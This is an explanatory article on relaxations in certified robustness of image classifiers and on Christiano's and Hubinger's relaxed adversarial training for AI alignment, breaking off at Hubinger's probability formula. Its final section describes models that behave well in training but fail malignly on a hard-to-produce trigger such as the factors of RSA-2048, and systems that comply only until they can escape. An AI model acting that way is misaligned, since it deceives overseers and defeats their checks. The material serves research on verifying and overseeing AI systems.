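# Relaxation in certified robustness and relaxed adversarial training

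## What a relaxation is and how it bounds the worst case

In mathematical optimization, a relaxation replaces a hard problem with a looser one that a computer can solve. The looser problem allows every solution of the original and some extra ones, so its answer bounds the answer to the original. The idea is old in operations research, and it entered the study of AI safety by two routes. In papers that first appeared in late 2017 and came out at conferences in 2018, two research groups used convex relaxations to prove that no small change to an image could fool a classifier. In the same period, Paul Christiano and then Evan Hubinger, who both work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), proposed a much less formal relaxation, in which an adversary looking for a model's catastrophic behaviour may describe a situation without having to produce it.

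Certified robustness and relaxed adversarial training both address the problem that a model can do well on average and still fail badly on some input.

### Training against the worst input

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) point out in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* that an image classifier may label almost every test image correctly, but its accuracy can fall to nearly zero when someone adds a small, carefully chosen change to each image. More testing on ordinary images will not reveal such changes, and there are too many possible changes to try them all. Even if each of the 784 pixels in a small greyscale image could only stay as it is or move one fixed step up or down, there would be 3^784 variants, or about 10^374.

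Cleverer exact methods can still be slow. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) mention in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the exact method Reluplex can take several hours to find the smallest harmful input change for a network with five inputs and 300 neurons. Computing the exact robustness of a general network is coNP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is both exact and fast on every network.

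Adversarial training is the practical response. It means training a model on the failures that an adversary finds, where the adversary is any search procedure, human or automatic, that looks for cases in which the model fails. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this down as a min-max problem. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, x for an input with correct label y, S for the set of allowed changes δ, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The goal is then

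min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the adversary's job and the outer minimum is the trainer's. If the inner maximum is small at some x, then no allowed change to x fools the model, simply because the maximum covers all of them.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum for a network of any substantial size. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. This attack starts at a random allowed point, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back into the allowed set if necessary, and repeats. They restarted the attack 100,000 times around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated points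 with a far higher loss might exist. Their best classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, kept an accuracy above 89% against the strongest attacks they tried. It therefore misclassified less than 11% of the test images under these attacks, but its true worst-case error rate could be higher.

An attack that stops before it has covered every allowed input gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Raghunathan and colleagues explain why such a bound is a poor training objective. Where the bound is loose, the objective looks better than it should, so the optimizer can move towards parameters for which the attack fails to find existing failures. They give the examples of defensive distillation and an early, one-step form of adversarial training, which both looked good until stronger attacks appeared. An upper bound instead makes parameters look worse than they are where it is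 loose, so the optimizer tends to avoid them.

### The definition

A relaxation supplies that upper bound. Suppose the original problem is to maximise f(x) over all x in a set F. A relaxation, as Ralphs, in *Computational Integer Programming*, defines it, is a second problem, to maximise g(x) over all x in a set R, with two properties:

- R contains everything in F;
- g(x) ≥ f(x) for every x in F.

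A relaxation can enlarge the allowed set to R, raise the objective from f to g, or do both. The relaxed maximum is then an upper bound on the original one. If x* is the worst real case, it also lies in R, so the relaxed maximum is at least g(x*), which is at least f(x*).

The textbook example comes from integer programming, where the unknowns must be whole numbers. Dropping that requirement makes the allowed set both larger and convex, as Hauser (2021) notes in *B6.3 Integer Programming*. The new maximum is a bound on the original because the set is larger, and the new problem is much easier because the set is convex. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A linear objective over such a set has no local peaks where a search could get stuck. A convex relaxation is one whose allowed set is convex, so a computer can efficiently find the optimum, or at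 least a valid bound on it.

When the quantity to maximise measures how badly a model fails, all this comes down to a chain:

worst failure found ≤ true worst case ≤ relaxed worst case

The model's behaviour counts as a failure above a chosen threshold. If an attack finds an input that exceeds the threshold, that input proves the model is unsafe. If the relaxed worst case is below the threshold, the calculation is a certificate, a checkable proof that no allowed input makes the model fail.

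But if the relaxed worst case is above the threshold, the original worst case may or may not be. The relaxed problem allows more cases than the original, and the bad case may be one of the extras. Kolter and Wong (2017) warn in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* that a point in their relaxed set may not match any actual path through the network. A failure in the relaxed problem that no real input produces is called a spurious failure.

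Looking for the real failure nearest to a relaxed one sometimes succeeds, and then the model is unsafe, but success isn't guaranteed. In integer programming, people similarly round relaxed solutions to whole numbers, and Hauser cautions that the rounded solution may be far from the best one.

### A worked example

Let x be a single number between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = max(x, 0), h₂ = max(−x, 0), f = x − h₁ + h₂

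The function max(z, 0), called ReLU, is a very common nonlinear step in neural networks, so f is a tiny network with two neurons. When x is positive, h₁ equals x and h₂ is 0. When x is negative, h₁ is 0 and h₂ equals −x. In both cases f is 0. If we count any value of f above 0.3 as a failure, this network never fails, and the question is whether a relaxation can prove that without trying every x.

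The method that takes the least computation bounds each quantity separately. Since x is at most 1, h₁ at least 0 and h₂ at most 1, f is at most 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. This bound is valid but too loose to be useful, because f could reach 2 only if x and h₂ were both 1, and h₂ is 0 whenever x is 1. Interval bounds of this kind ignore all dependencies between the quantities.

A better attempt keeps the link between each neuron and its own input. Kolter and Wong replace each ReLU by its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains its graph. If the neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the hull is a triangle:

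h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

If z cannot change sign, the ReLU is already a straight line and needs no relaxing. Here l = −1 and u = 1, so the constraints are h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ x and h₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2 for the first neuron, and h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ −x and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2 for the second. For a given x, f is largest when h₁ is as small and h₂ as large as these constraints allow, which gives f = (1 − |x|)/2. This peaks at 0.5 when x = 0, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.5.

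The bound has dropped from 2 to 0.5, but it is still above 0.3, so there is still no proof. The failure is spurious, because h₂ is 0 in the real network when x = 0.

The triangles leave out the fact that the two neurons share an input. For every real x, h₁ − h₂ = x. Adding this equation as a constraint removes no real case, so the problem remains a relaxation, and it forces f = x − (h₁ − h₂) = 0. The bound is now below 0.3, so the network is provably safe. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, use a similar example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). Treating its neurons one at a time also gives inexact bounds, while treating them jointly gives exactly 0.

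Splitting into cases also works. Both ReLUs are linear and f is 0 when x ≥ 0, and also when x ≤ 0. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) measures the error of a relaxed ReLU by the area between its bounds. By that measure, each neuron here has an error of 2 under interval bounds, 0.5 under the triangle and 0 after the split. Splitting this way, known as branch and bound, is exact if it runs to the end, but a network with n undecided neurons may need up to 2ⁿ cases.

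### Dual solutions

Ralphs states that the relaxation must be solved to optimality to give a valid bound. A search over the two triangles that stopped at x = 1, h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 would return f = 0, although the relaxed maximum is 0.5. An unfinished search gives only a lower bound on the maximum over the set it searches, whether that set is the real one or the relaxed one.

Duality gets round this. The idea is to prove the bound by adding up constraints. Take half of "h₁ ≥ 0" and half of "h₁ ≥ x". Together they give h₁ ≥ x/2. Then take the whole of "h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2". So

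f = x − h₁ + h₂ ≤ x − x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2

Anyone can check this by hand, without any search. The weights (1/2, 1/2 and 1) are a dual solution, which is a set of weights on the constraints that yields a valid bound.

The bound is valid even if the weights are not the best ones. Putting all the weight on "h₁ ≥ 0" and none on "h₁ ≥ x" in the same sum gives f ≤ (1 + x)/2, which is at most 1 and so looser than 0.5. In general, a weight of a on "h₁ ≥ x" and 1 − a on "h₁ ≥ 0" proves that f ≤ 1/2 + |1/2 − a|, so a poor choice of a only loosens the bound. No choice gives a bound below 0.5, because the two triangles contain a point where f is 0.5. Salman and colleagues proved, under mild conditions, that for relaxations built layer by layer the best weights reach the relaxed optimum exactly. If that optimum is too loose, better weights cannot tighten it.

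This matters for large networks because finding the best weights takes a lot of computation. Kolter and Wong fix the weight a at u/(u − l) when they compute bounds for the inner layers, because that choice makes the calculation linear. In the example it equals 1/2, which is the best value, but it may not be the best when the interval is not centered on zero. Later tools tune the corresponding slopes by gradient descent. According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), tools that propagate bounds in this way have won every recent edition of the field's verification competition.

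### Soundness, tractability and slack

How useful a relaxation is depends on three properties. The first is soundness, which means that the relaxed problem covers every real failure. If a complete search of the relaxed problem finds no failure, none exists. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a relaxation stays sound however loose it is, and the bound of 2 in the example is as sound as the bound of 0. A relaxation becomes unsound when it leaves out cases that can occur. If someone had estimated the range of x from a sample as −0.9 to 0.9, the proofs above would not cover x = 1.

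Tractability means that someone can solve the relaxed problem or bound its optimum. It is a separate requirement from soundness and tightness, because any problem is a sound and perfectly tight relaxation of itself but is no easier to solve. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* states that a fixed relaxation of a ReLU network takes a constant number of passes over the weights, while exact methods take time exponential in the number of undecided neurons in the worst case. The claim that exact methods cannot avoid this exponential worst case rests on unproved assumptions in complexity theory, at least P ≠ NP. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) observes that producing the tightest possible relaxation of a whole network is no easier than solving the original problem, which is why most methods relax one small piece at a time.

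Slack is the gap between the relaxed worst case and the true one. In the example it falls from 2 to 0.5 and then to 0, but reaching 0 does not generalise. Mao and colleagues proved that for any fixed convex relaxation, there are ReLU networks with arbitrarily large slack. In one of their examples, the first layer of a small network can output the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not (1, 1), the point halfway between them. Any convex set that contains the first two points must also contain the third. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is 0 at (1, 1) and at least 1 at every point the first layer can produce. So the true minimum is 1, but even the best layer-by-layer convex relaxation cannot prove a lower bound above 0.

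Salman and colleagues measured the slack in real networks by solving the best layer-by-layer relaxation exactly for a range of classifiers, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives the share of MNIST test images that an adversary can get misclassified, for three networks of the same small architecture. The exact solver had a one-hour time limit, so it gives only a range for two of the networks.

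| How the network was trained | Largest change per pixel | Error with no attack | Attack (lower bound) | Exact solver | Best layer-by-layer relaxation (upper bound) | Quick dual bound (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Against a relaxation | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

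For the network trained against attacks, the true worst-case error is between 16% and 34%, but the best relaxation of this type proves only that it is below 62%. Solving the relaxation exactly takes an enormous amount of computation and improves on the quick dual bound by about ten points, so most of the gap remains. The last network has the same architecture and uses the same relaxation, but its gap is under three points because its training reduced the relaxed worst case itself.

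## Convex relaxations that prove a classifier robust

Two papers that appeared at almost the same time introduced training a network on its relaxed worst case. Kolter and Wong bounded the worst case with linear programs. Raghunathan and colleagues used a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which the unknown is a matrix. Both let each pixel change by at most ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so at ε = 0.1 each pixel can change by up to a tenth of its range.

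### Linear programs for deep networks

A ReLU network with several layers maps an image x to a vector of scores, one for each label. Each allowed change to x produces such a vector, and Kolter and Wong call the set of all these vectors the adversarial polytope. If the correct label has the highest score in every vector in this set, no allowed change makes the network misclassify x.

The set is not convex, but an integer program can describe it exactly. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, so that the neuron may be on or off. Give it a switch a and require

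h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), a = 0 or 1

With a = 1 these constraints force h = z, and with a = 0 they force h = 0, which is what a ReLU does. The standard relaxation lets a be any number between 0 and 1. The upper bound on h is then loosest at a = (z − l)/(u − l), where it becomes h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). This is the upper edge of the triangle in the worked example, so the triangle is the integer program without the requirement that a be a whole number. Replacing every undecided ReLU with a triangle gives a larger, convex set of output vectors.

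For each wrong label, a linear program finds the correct label's smallest lead over it anywhere in this larger set. If this lead is positive for all nine wrong digits, the image is certified robust.

Solving these programs directly would take far too long. Each has as many unknowns as the network has activations, and training would need nine of them for every image at every step. Kolter and Wong therefore turn to the dual, which has the form of the same network run backwards. The calculation starts at the output with the weights +1 for the correct label and −1 for the wrong one, and multiplies them by each layer's transposed weight matrix in turn. At a neuron that is always on, the weight passes through unchanged. At a neuron that is always off, it becomes 0. At an undecided neuron it depends on the sign:

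- If the weight is negative, the adversary wants h to be large, so the upper edge of the triangle applies. The weight shrinks by the factor u/(u − l), and the bound pays a charge of u|l|/(u − l) times the size of the weight.
- If the weight is positive, the adversary wants h to be small. The weight shrinks by a factor α, which can be any number between 0 and 1, and there is no charge.

Let g be the vector of weights that arrives at the pixels. Then

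lead ≥ A − ε‖g‖₁ − R

where A is the value at the unchanged image of the linear function that the backward pass produces, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g, and R is the sum of the charges. In the worked example, the weight arriving at x was 0 and the only charge was 1/2, for h₂, which is where the bound of 0.5 came from. The α's are dual weights, so any choice of them is valid, and a single backward pass is enough for a certificate.

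The calculation needs l and u for every neuron. In the first layer, their exact values are the neuron's input at x minus and plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For each later layer, the same backward calculation bounds a single neuron's input instead of the lead. Wider intervals enlarge the triangles, so the relaxation allows more activations that no real input can produce. This step also scales worst, because it takes roughly one pass for every pixel and one for every undecided neuron.

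Because the bound is differentiable, it can replace the inner maximum in the min-max problem, and the network can be trained with ordinary gradient descent. Kolter and Wong trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers this way on MNIST at ε = 0.1. It misclassifies 1.80% of the test images with no attack and 4.11% under projected gradient descent, and the certificates prove that no attack within the limit can raise the error above 5.82%. A normally trained network misclassifies only 1.07% of unchanged images, but the same attack raises its error to 81.68%, and the method cannot certify any test image for it.

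Training took about five hours on one graphics processor, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as normal training. Accuracy also fell on harder images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the error with no attack rose from 9.36% to 21.73%, though the method proved that the error under the attacks considered never exceeds 34.53%.

### A semidefinite program for one hidden layer

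Raghunathan and colleagues start from the gradient. Let f(x) be the lead of a wrong label over the correct one, so that the attack succeeds when f is positive. If f were linear with weights w, the worst allowed change would raise it by exactly ε‖w‖₁. For a curved f, using the gradient at x in place of w gives only an approximation, and a network can make that approximation useless by curving sharply just beside each training image. The largest gradient anywhere in the allowed region does give a true bound:

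f(x̃) ≤ f(x) + ε · max ‖∇f‖₁

For a network with one hidden layer, the gradient depends on the input only through the slopes s of the hidden neurons, each of which lies between 0 and 1. The next step is to let the slopes take any values in that range, including combinations that no allowed input produces. A sum of absolute values equals the maximum of a weighted sum of the same terms, with weights t between −1 and 1, so the problem becomes maximising a quadratic expression in s and t.

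This closely resembles MAXCUT, the problem of splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. MAXCUT is NP-hard, but Raghunathan and colleagues adapted a good semidefinite relaxation of it that Goemans and Williamson had found in 1995. They rescale the unknowns and collect them in a vector y with D entries, so the expression becomes a weighted sum of products yᵢyⱼ, with weights Mᵢⱼ from the network. The relaxation replaces each product yᵢyⱼ with an entry Pᵢⱼ of a matrix P, and requires only that P has no negative eigenvalues and that its diagonal entries are at most 1. Every allowed y gives such a matrix, so the relaxation is sound, but many such matrices don't come from any single y.

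Again the dual makes training affordable. For any numbers c₁, …, c_D,

Σ MᵢⱼPᵢⱼ ≤ D · λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σ max(cᵢ, 0)

where diag(c) is the matrix with the numbers c on its diagonal, and λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or 0 if all are negative. To see why, split M into M − diag(c) and diag(c). The first part contributes at most λ⁺ times the sum of P's diagonal entries, which is at most D, and the second contributes at most Σ max(cᵢ, 0). Training adjusts c along with the network's weights, and the main expense is finding the top eigenvector of a matrix. M does not depend on the image, so one bound for each pair of labels serves the whole dataset.

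On MNIST at ε = 0.1, their network with 500 hidden neurons has an error of 4.2% with no attack and about 15% under projected gradient descent. The certificate proves that no attack within this ε can raise the error above 35%.

### Each bound works on its own networks

Kolter and Wong also trained a network of this one-layer design with their own method, and Raghunathan and colleagues computed both bounds for both networks.

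| Network | Error under attack | Semidefinite bound | Linear-program bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Trained on the linear-program bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

For the network in the first row, the linear-program bound on error is 99%, which is almost worthless. The semidefinite bound proves that this network's error never exceeds 35%, so at least 64 percentage points of the linear-program bound are slack. For the other network, the semidefinite bound is 93%, and at least 67 points of it are slack. Neither relaxation is tighter in general. Training gives each network weights for which the relaxation used in training is tight.

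A certificate is therefore informative mostly for networks trained to have one. Raghunathan and colleagues compare this with software. No method can decide the interesting properties of every program, but programmers can write programs that a computer can verify. They suggest that training can similarly find networks that are easy to verify. The drawback is that developers have to plan for the certificate before training, because a certificate for a normally trained network is usually vacuous.

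### Getting past the barrier

After 2018 many groups looked for faster and tighter versions of the linear-program bound, but the best layer-by-layer relaxation limited how much they could gain. Salman and colleagues proved that, for common activation functions, the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem gives exactly the same bound as this relaxation. In their experiments, the smallest harmful change an attack found was consistently 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest change the relaxation could prove harmless.

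Their result does not cover methods that handle several neurons together or split the problem into cases, and the strongest current tools do both. A team led from the University of Illinois maintains one such tool, α,β-CROWN. It propagates linear bounds through the network, splits undecided neurons into cases, and adds extra constraints called cutting planes, such as h₁ − h₂ = x in the worked example.

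The annual verification competition gives a rough idea of how much case splits and cutting planes add to linear bounds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties in the main track. A deliberately simple entry that uses only the linear bounds proved 544. This gap somewhat overstates the benefit, because the simple tool ran without a graphics processor and the designers of some benchmarks had removed the cases that plain linear bounds could settle.

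### The paradox of interval bounds

For training, researchers instead moved towards interval bounds, the loosest relaxation in the worked example. Interval bound propagation encloses the activations of each layer in a box. A layer with weights W and biases b turns a box with centre μ and radius r into one with centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026). A ReLU then acts on the two ends of each interval. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

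Gowal and colleagues trained networks on these boxes in 2018, and the approach has led ever since. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) call it perhaps surprising that such a loose bound gives the best results.

The cross-comparison gives part of the answer, since slack on an arbitrary network matters little if training can reshape the network until the slack is small. It is less obvious why interval bounds do this better than triangle relaxations. A likely reason is that interval bounds change gradually with the weights, because they consist of sums, absolute values and ReLUs. Some tighter methods choose, for each undecided neuron, a lower line of slope 0 or 1, depending on whether u or |l| is larger. A tiny change in the weights can flip the choice and make the training loss jump. These jumps can't be the full explanation,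 since Kolter and Wong's fixed slopes do not jump. But their factors u/(u − l) multiply from layer to layer, which may make the resulting function harder to optimise.

Recent methods separate training from proof further. SABR runs an attack and puts a small box around the point it finds, covering only part of the allowed region. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the interval bound and the loss under attack. Neither training loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, which is acceptable as long as a sound verifier checks the finished network.

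That final check can now substantially raise the share of images certified. For one published MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, linear bounds alone certify 51.35% of the test images at ε = 2/255, and case splitting raises this to 63.24%. At ε = 8/255 the corresponding figures are 34.64% and 35.44%, so the slower verifier adds little.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

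Ladner and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on six recent networks trained with MTL-IBP, using 10,000 test images for each network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of somewhat larger photographs.

| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy with no attack | Certified accuracy | Undecided at time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
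| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The wide network at 2/255 may well be more robust than the standard one. Its true worst-case accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%, while the standard network's is between 66.04% and 72.62%. The verifier times out on too many images to determine which is higher.

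Progress has stalled at the larger radius, 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues retuned the 2018 interval method and reached 35.35% certified accuracy, while the best earlier published figure in their comparison, for any method, was 35.44%. They also found that researchers commonly tune settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead, the results were almost always worse, so published figures, including most of their own, are somewhat too high.

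Verification tools have improved more steadily. In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases by proof or counterexample. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came within 3% of α,β-CROWN's score. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, though some of its 18 cases let only one pixel change. The competition's vision transformers, which apply the architecture behind language models to images, have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

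Some benchmarks test more than independent changes to each pixel. In one, a generative model turns a few numbers into slanted versions of a digit, which are fed to the classifier. A small region around those numbers represents a family of realistic distortions, and the verifier treats the two models as one network.

### Language models

Nobody has certified the behaviour of a whole large language model in this way, partly because the set of possible inputs is so large. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try them all. A relaxation avoids this by reasoning about the weights, but it still needs a compact description of the inputs it has to cover.

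One benchmark in the competition gets such a description by shrinking the problem. A separate model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden neurons decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The verifier proves that the classifier gives the right answer throughout a box containing a sentence and its generated paraphrases. The proof does not cover paraphrases outside the box.

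Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply certificates to parts of GPT-2 and other small language models. For each word, they take the convex hull of its synonyms' embeddings (the vectors that represent words inside the model). This covers every combination of synonyms without listing them, but it also includes points that match no word. They certify how closely an interpretable stand-in for a layer follows the layer itself. Training the stand-in with verification in mind cut the certified gap by about 90% at one layer of GPT-2. Still, they could prove for only two or three of its 20 most active features that the feature survives a change of synonyms.

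The verifier does not scale to the full model, so each layer gets its own set, built from activations computed at that layer rather than by propagating the original set through the earlier layers. Each certificate covers only its own layer's set, so the certificates together do not prove anything about the full model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certificates for attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, but only in the first two layers of GPT-2.

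### Proofs on real computers

All these proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers round at every step. A lead that is slightly positive in exact arithmetic can therefore come out negative on a particular processor. PyRAT, a French tool that took third place in 2026, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but many other tools do not guarantee this.

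Rounding has made it unclear which answers are correct. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell slightly outside the input limits, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to stay exactly within the limits. If a counterexample's output missed the failure condition by no more than 0.0001, it still earned points but could not count against a tool that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues concede that results in borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

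Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. One benchmark contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find, to expose tools that falsely claim a proof. Across the main track, the organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that a separate program can check, but for now anyone relying on a "proved" verdict has to trust the verifier's code.

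## Christiano's and Hubinger's proposal to search over descriptions of inputs

Neural network verifiers start from a written set of inputs and a written failure condition, such as a wrong label getting the highest score. Nobody knows how to write down either one for an AI system that gives advice or acts in the world. Christiano discussed such systems in a February 2018 essay. He thought the difficulty of handling the worst case was one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with known methods might be impossible.

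### Malign failures

Christiano wanted a worst-case guarantee only against malign failures, in which the system stays competent but serves a purpose that nobody intended. He distinguished these from benign failures, in which the system handles an unfamiliar situation badly.

The line between them isn't always sharp. Suppose a system predicts a person's preferences and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. Even a small error in the prediction can then make a powerful search work against what the person really wants. Christiano hoped to sharpen the line by aiming for corrigible behaviour, which keeps people in control of the system, rather than optimal behaviour, but he called this hope highly speculative.

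He also assumed an overseer much smarter than the model being trained. Amplification would supply this overseer by building it from a model, for example by letting a human consult many copies of the model. Such an overseer could plausibly recognise a catastrophe from an input and an output. The task is then to find a model that never produces an output the overseer would call catastrophic.

Adversarial training is the obvious method, but the adversary will miss some failures. In Christiano's illustration, finding a model's Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, so doubling the search time finds only one more failure. If deployment is equivalent to a thousand times as much searching as training, about ten failures will appear that the adversary never found.

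He lists several ways to make the adversary's job easier. The adversary can look only for malign failures, which are fewer. It can use transparency tools, which help explain a network's internal computation, to identify dangerous circumstances before searching for an input that produces them. The trainer can also relax the problem by letting the adversary do more than a real input could, such as alter the model's internal computation.

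Christiano expected transparency tools to work better on malign failures than on benign ones. Gradient descent shapes only the parts of a network that do something during training, so a part that never runs during training can't become intelligent. A malign failure needs intelligence, so it must reuse computation that also runs during training, where an overseer might notice it. He imagines aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans solve the problems in every test, but they do so because they fear death, and they would stop at the first chance of escape. The aliens could discover this only by looking inside the humans' heads.

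### Verification as a search with more freedom

Christiano's account of verification connects these ideas to convex relaxations. An adversary tries to find an input on which the system behaves badly. The dual problem is to prove that no such input exists. In the simplest case, the proof lists every possible input and checks that the system behaves well on each. This list is exponentially long, and the adversary's search is also exponentially hard.

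A proof system reduces both problems by allowing more attacks than real inputs provide. One short argument can then rule out a whole class of attacks, as the three dual weights in the worked example did for infinitely many values of x. The extra attacks depend on the kind of proof. With proofs in first-order logic, the adversary may offer any mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms and contains an attack. With certain linear-programming proofs, the adversary attacks a particular extension of the model.

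For sum-of-squares proofs, the adversary looks for a pseudodistribution over attacks, which assigns an average to every polynomial up to some degree. It must give every square an average of at least 0, as a real probability distribution would, but there may be no real distribution with those averages. Suppose three unknowns must each be +1 or −1. At least two always agree, so their three pairwise products add up to at least −1. A pseudodistribution of degree 2 can still give each product an average of −1/2, for a total of −3/2.

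The matrix P in the semidefinite program of Raghunathan and colleagues works the same way. Its entries stand in for averages of the products yᵢyⱼ, and requiring P to have no negative eigenvalues enforces the rule that the average of a square can't be negative.

Verification also needs a specification, a formal statement of what counts as failure. Christiano thought this requirement was more likely to make verification unworkable than the size of the models was. One partial answer is to verify a fast model against a trustworthy model of the overseer, which can be slow because it never has to run in deployment. Another is to verify a model at each step of amplification and use it to build the trusted overseer for the next step.

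The suggestion that leads to relaxed adversarial training starts from an external catastrophe-checker instead of a written specification. The checker could be a human with AI assistants who judges whether the model's behaviour on an input is catastrophic. The next step is to relax the checker too, so that it can judge the adversary's extra attacks, and then to build an adversary against this relaxed checker. Christiano remarks that the dual would then have "a subtle statistical interpretation" and would no longer be a traditional certificate, but he does not work out the interpretation. Presumably the difficulty is that a proof can reason about a formula but not about a human judge, who can only be asked questions. The remaining evidence is that a capable adversary tried to convince the judge and failed.

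### Pseudo-inputs and acceptability

Christiano published a more developed version as an update in 2019. In this version, the adversary may offer a pseudo-input instead of an actual input. A pseudo-input is a description of an input or a condition on it.

His best-known example shows why this might help. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, and nobody knew its two prime factors when he wrote. Suppose a model behaves badly only when its input contains those factors. Even an adversary that understands the model perfectly can't produce such an input without factoring the number, but someone may well publish the factors while the model is in use. The description "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is easy to write, and an overseer who understands how the model works could use it to predict what the model would do on such an input.

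The same problem arises with any trigger that is easier to recognise than to produce. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Hubinger adds the example of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians know that RSA-2048 is not prime, so an adversary can prove that some input contains its factors. But no adversary in 2019 could have proved that some input contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a model with that trigger would have passed if the rules had required such a demonstration.

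Descriptions are useful only if a good model can meet the standard applied to them, so Christiano sets a standard lower than good performance. He calls it "acceptability", a minimal standard that a model should never violate. Hubinger quotes two requirements for it. First, a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average should be good enough. Second, requiring acceptability should not make a hard training problem much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is failing to do anything interesting.

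Corrigibility is one candidate for the standard. *AI Alignment 2018-2019 Review* (2020) argues that robustness to every kind of mistake is too much to ask, since humans don't achieve it either. Corrigibility looks easier to verify, because the concept doesn't seem to depend on the system's domain.

Christiano then sets two conditions on the pseudo-inputs themselves:

- The model can still behave acceptably on every pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
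- The adversary can easily find a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, if there is one.

The condition on the model limits how loose the relaxation can be. Hubinger gives the example of "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone". No model could pass on this description, because the failure is part of it, so Christiano has to exclude it, but he allows "an input that contains X". The condition on the adversary requires tractability.

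Neither condition amounts to soundness, the property that the relaxed problem covers every real failure. Covering every real input is easy, since "exactly this input" is a description. But the checker must also flag at least one description for each real failure, and the search must not stop before finding it. In a linear program, arithmetic guarantees the equivalent of both requirements, because the constraints provably include every real case and a dual solution bounds what an unfinished search could have missed. The proposal instead relies on a judge and a trained adversary being good enough.

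### Hubinger's probability formula

Hubinger starts by turning Christiano's idea into a training penalty. Let M be the model and Amp(M) its amplified version, for instance a human who can consult M. Amp(M) proposes a pseudo-input on which M seems particularly likely to act unacceptably, then judges whether M is unacceptable on it. The penalty is 1 if Amp(M) judges M unacceptable and 0 otherwise.

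This version depends on someone excluding unfair descriptions by hand. It also treats a far-fetched situation like one that will come up every day. Hubinger therefore weights each description α by how likely it is:

P(unacceptable) ≈ max over α of P(α) × P(unacceptable given α)

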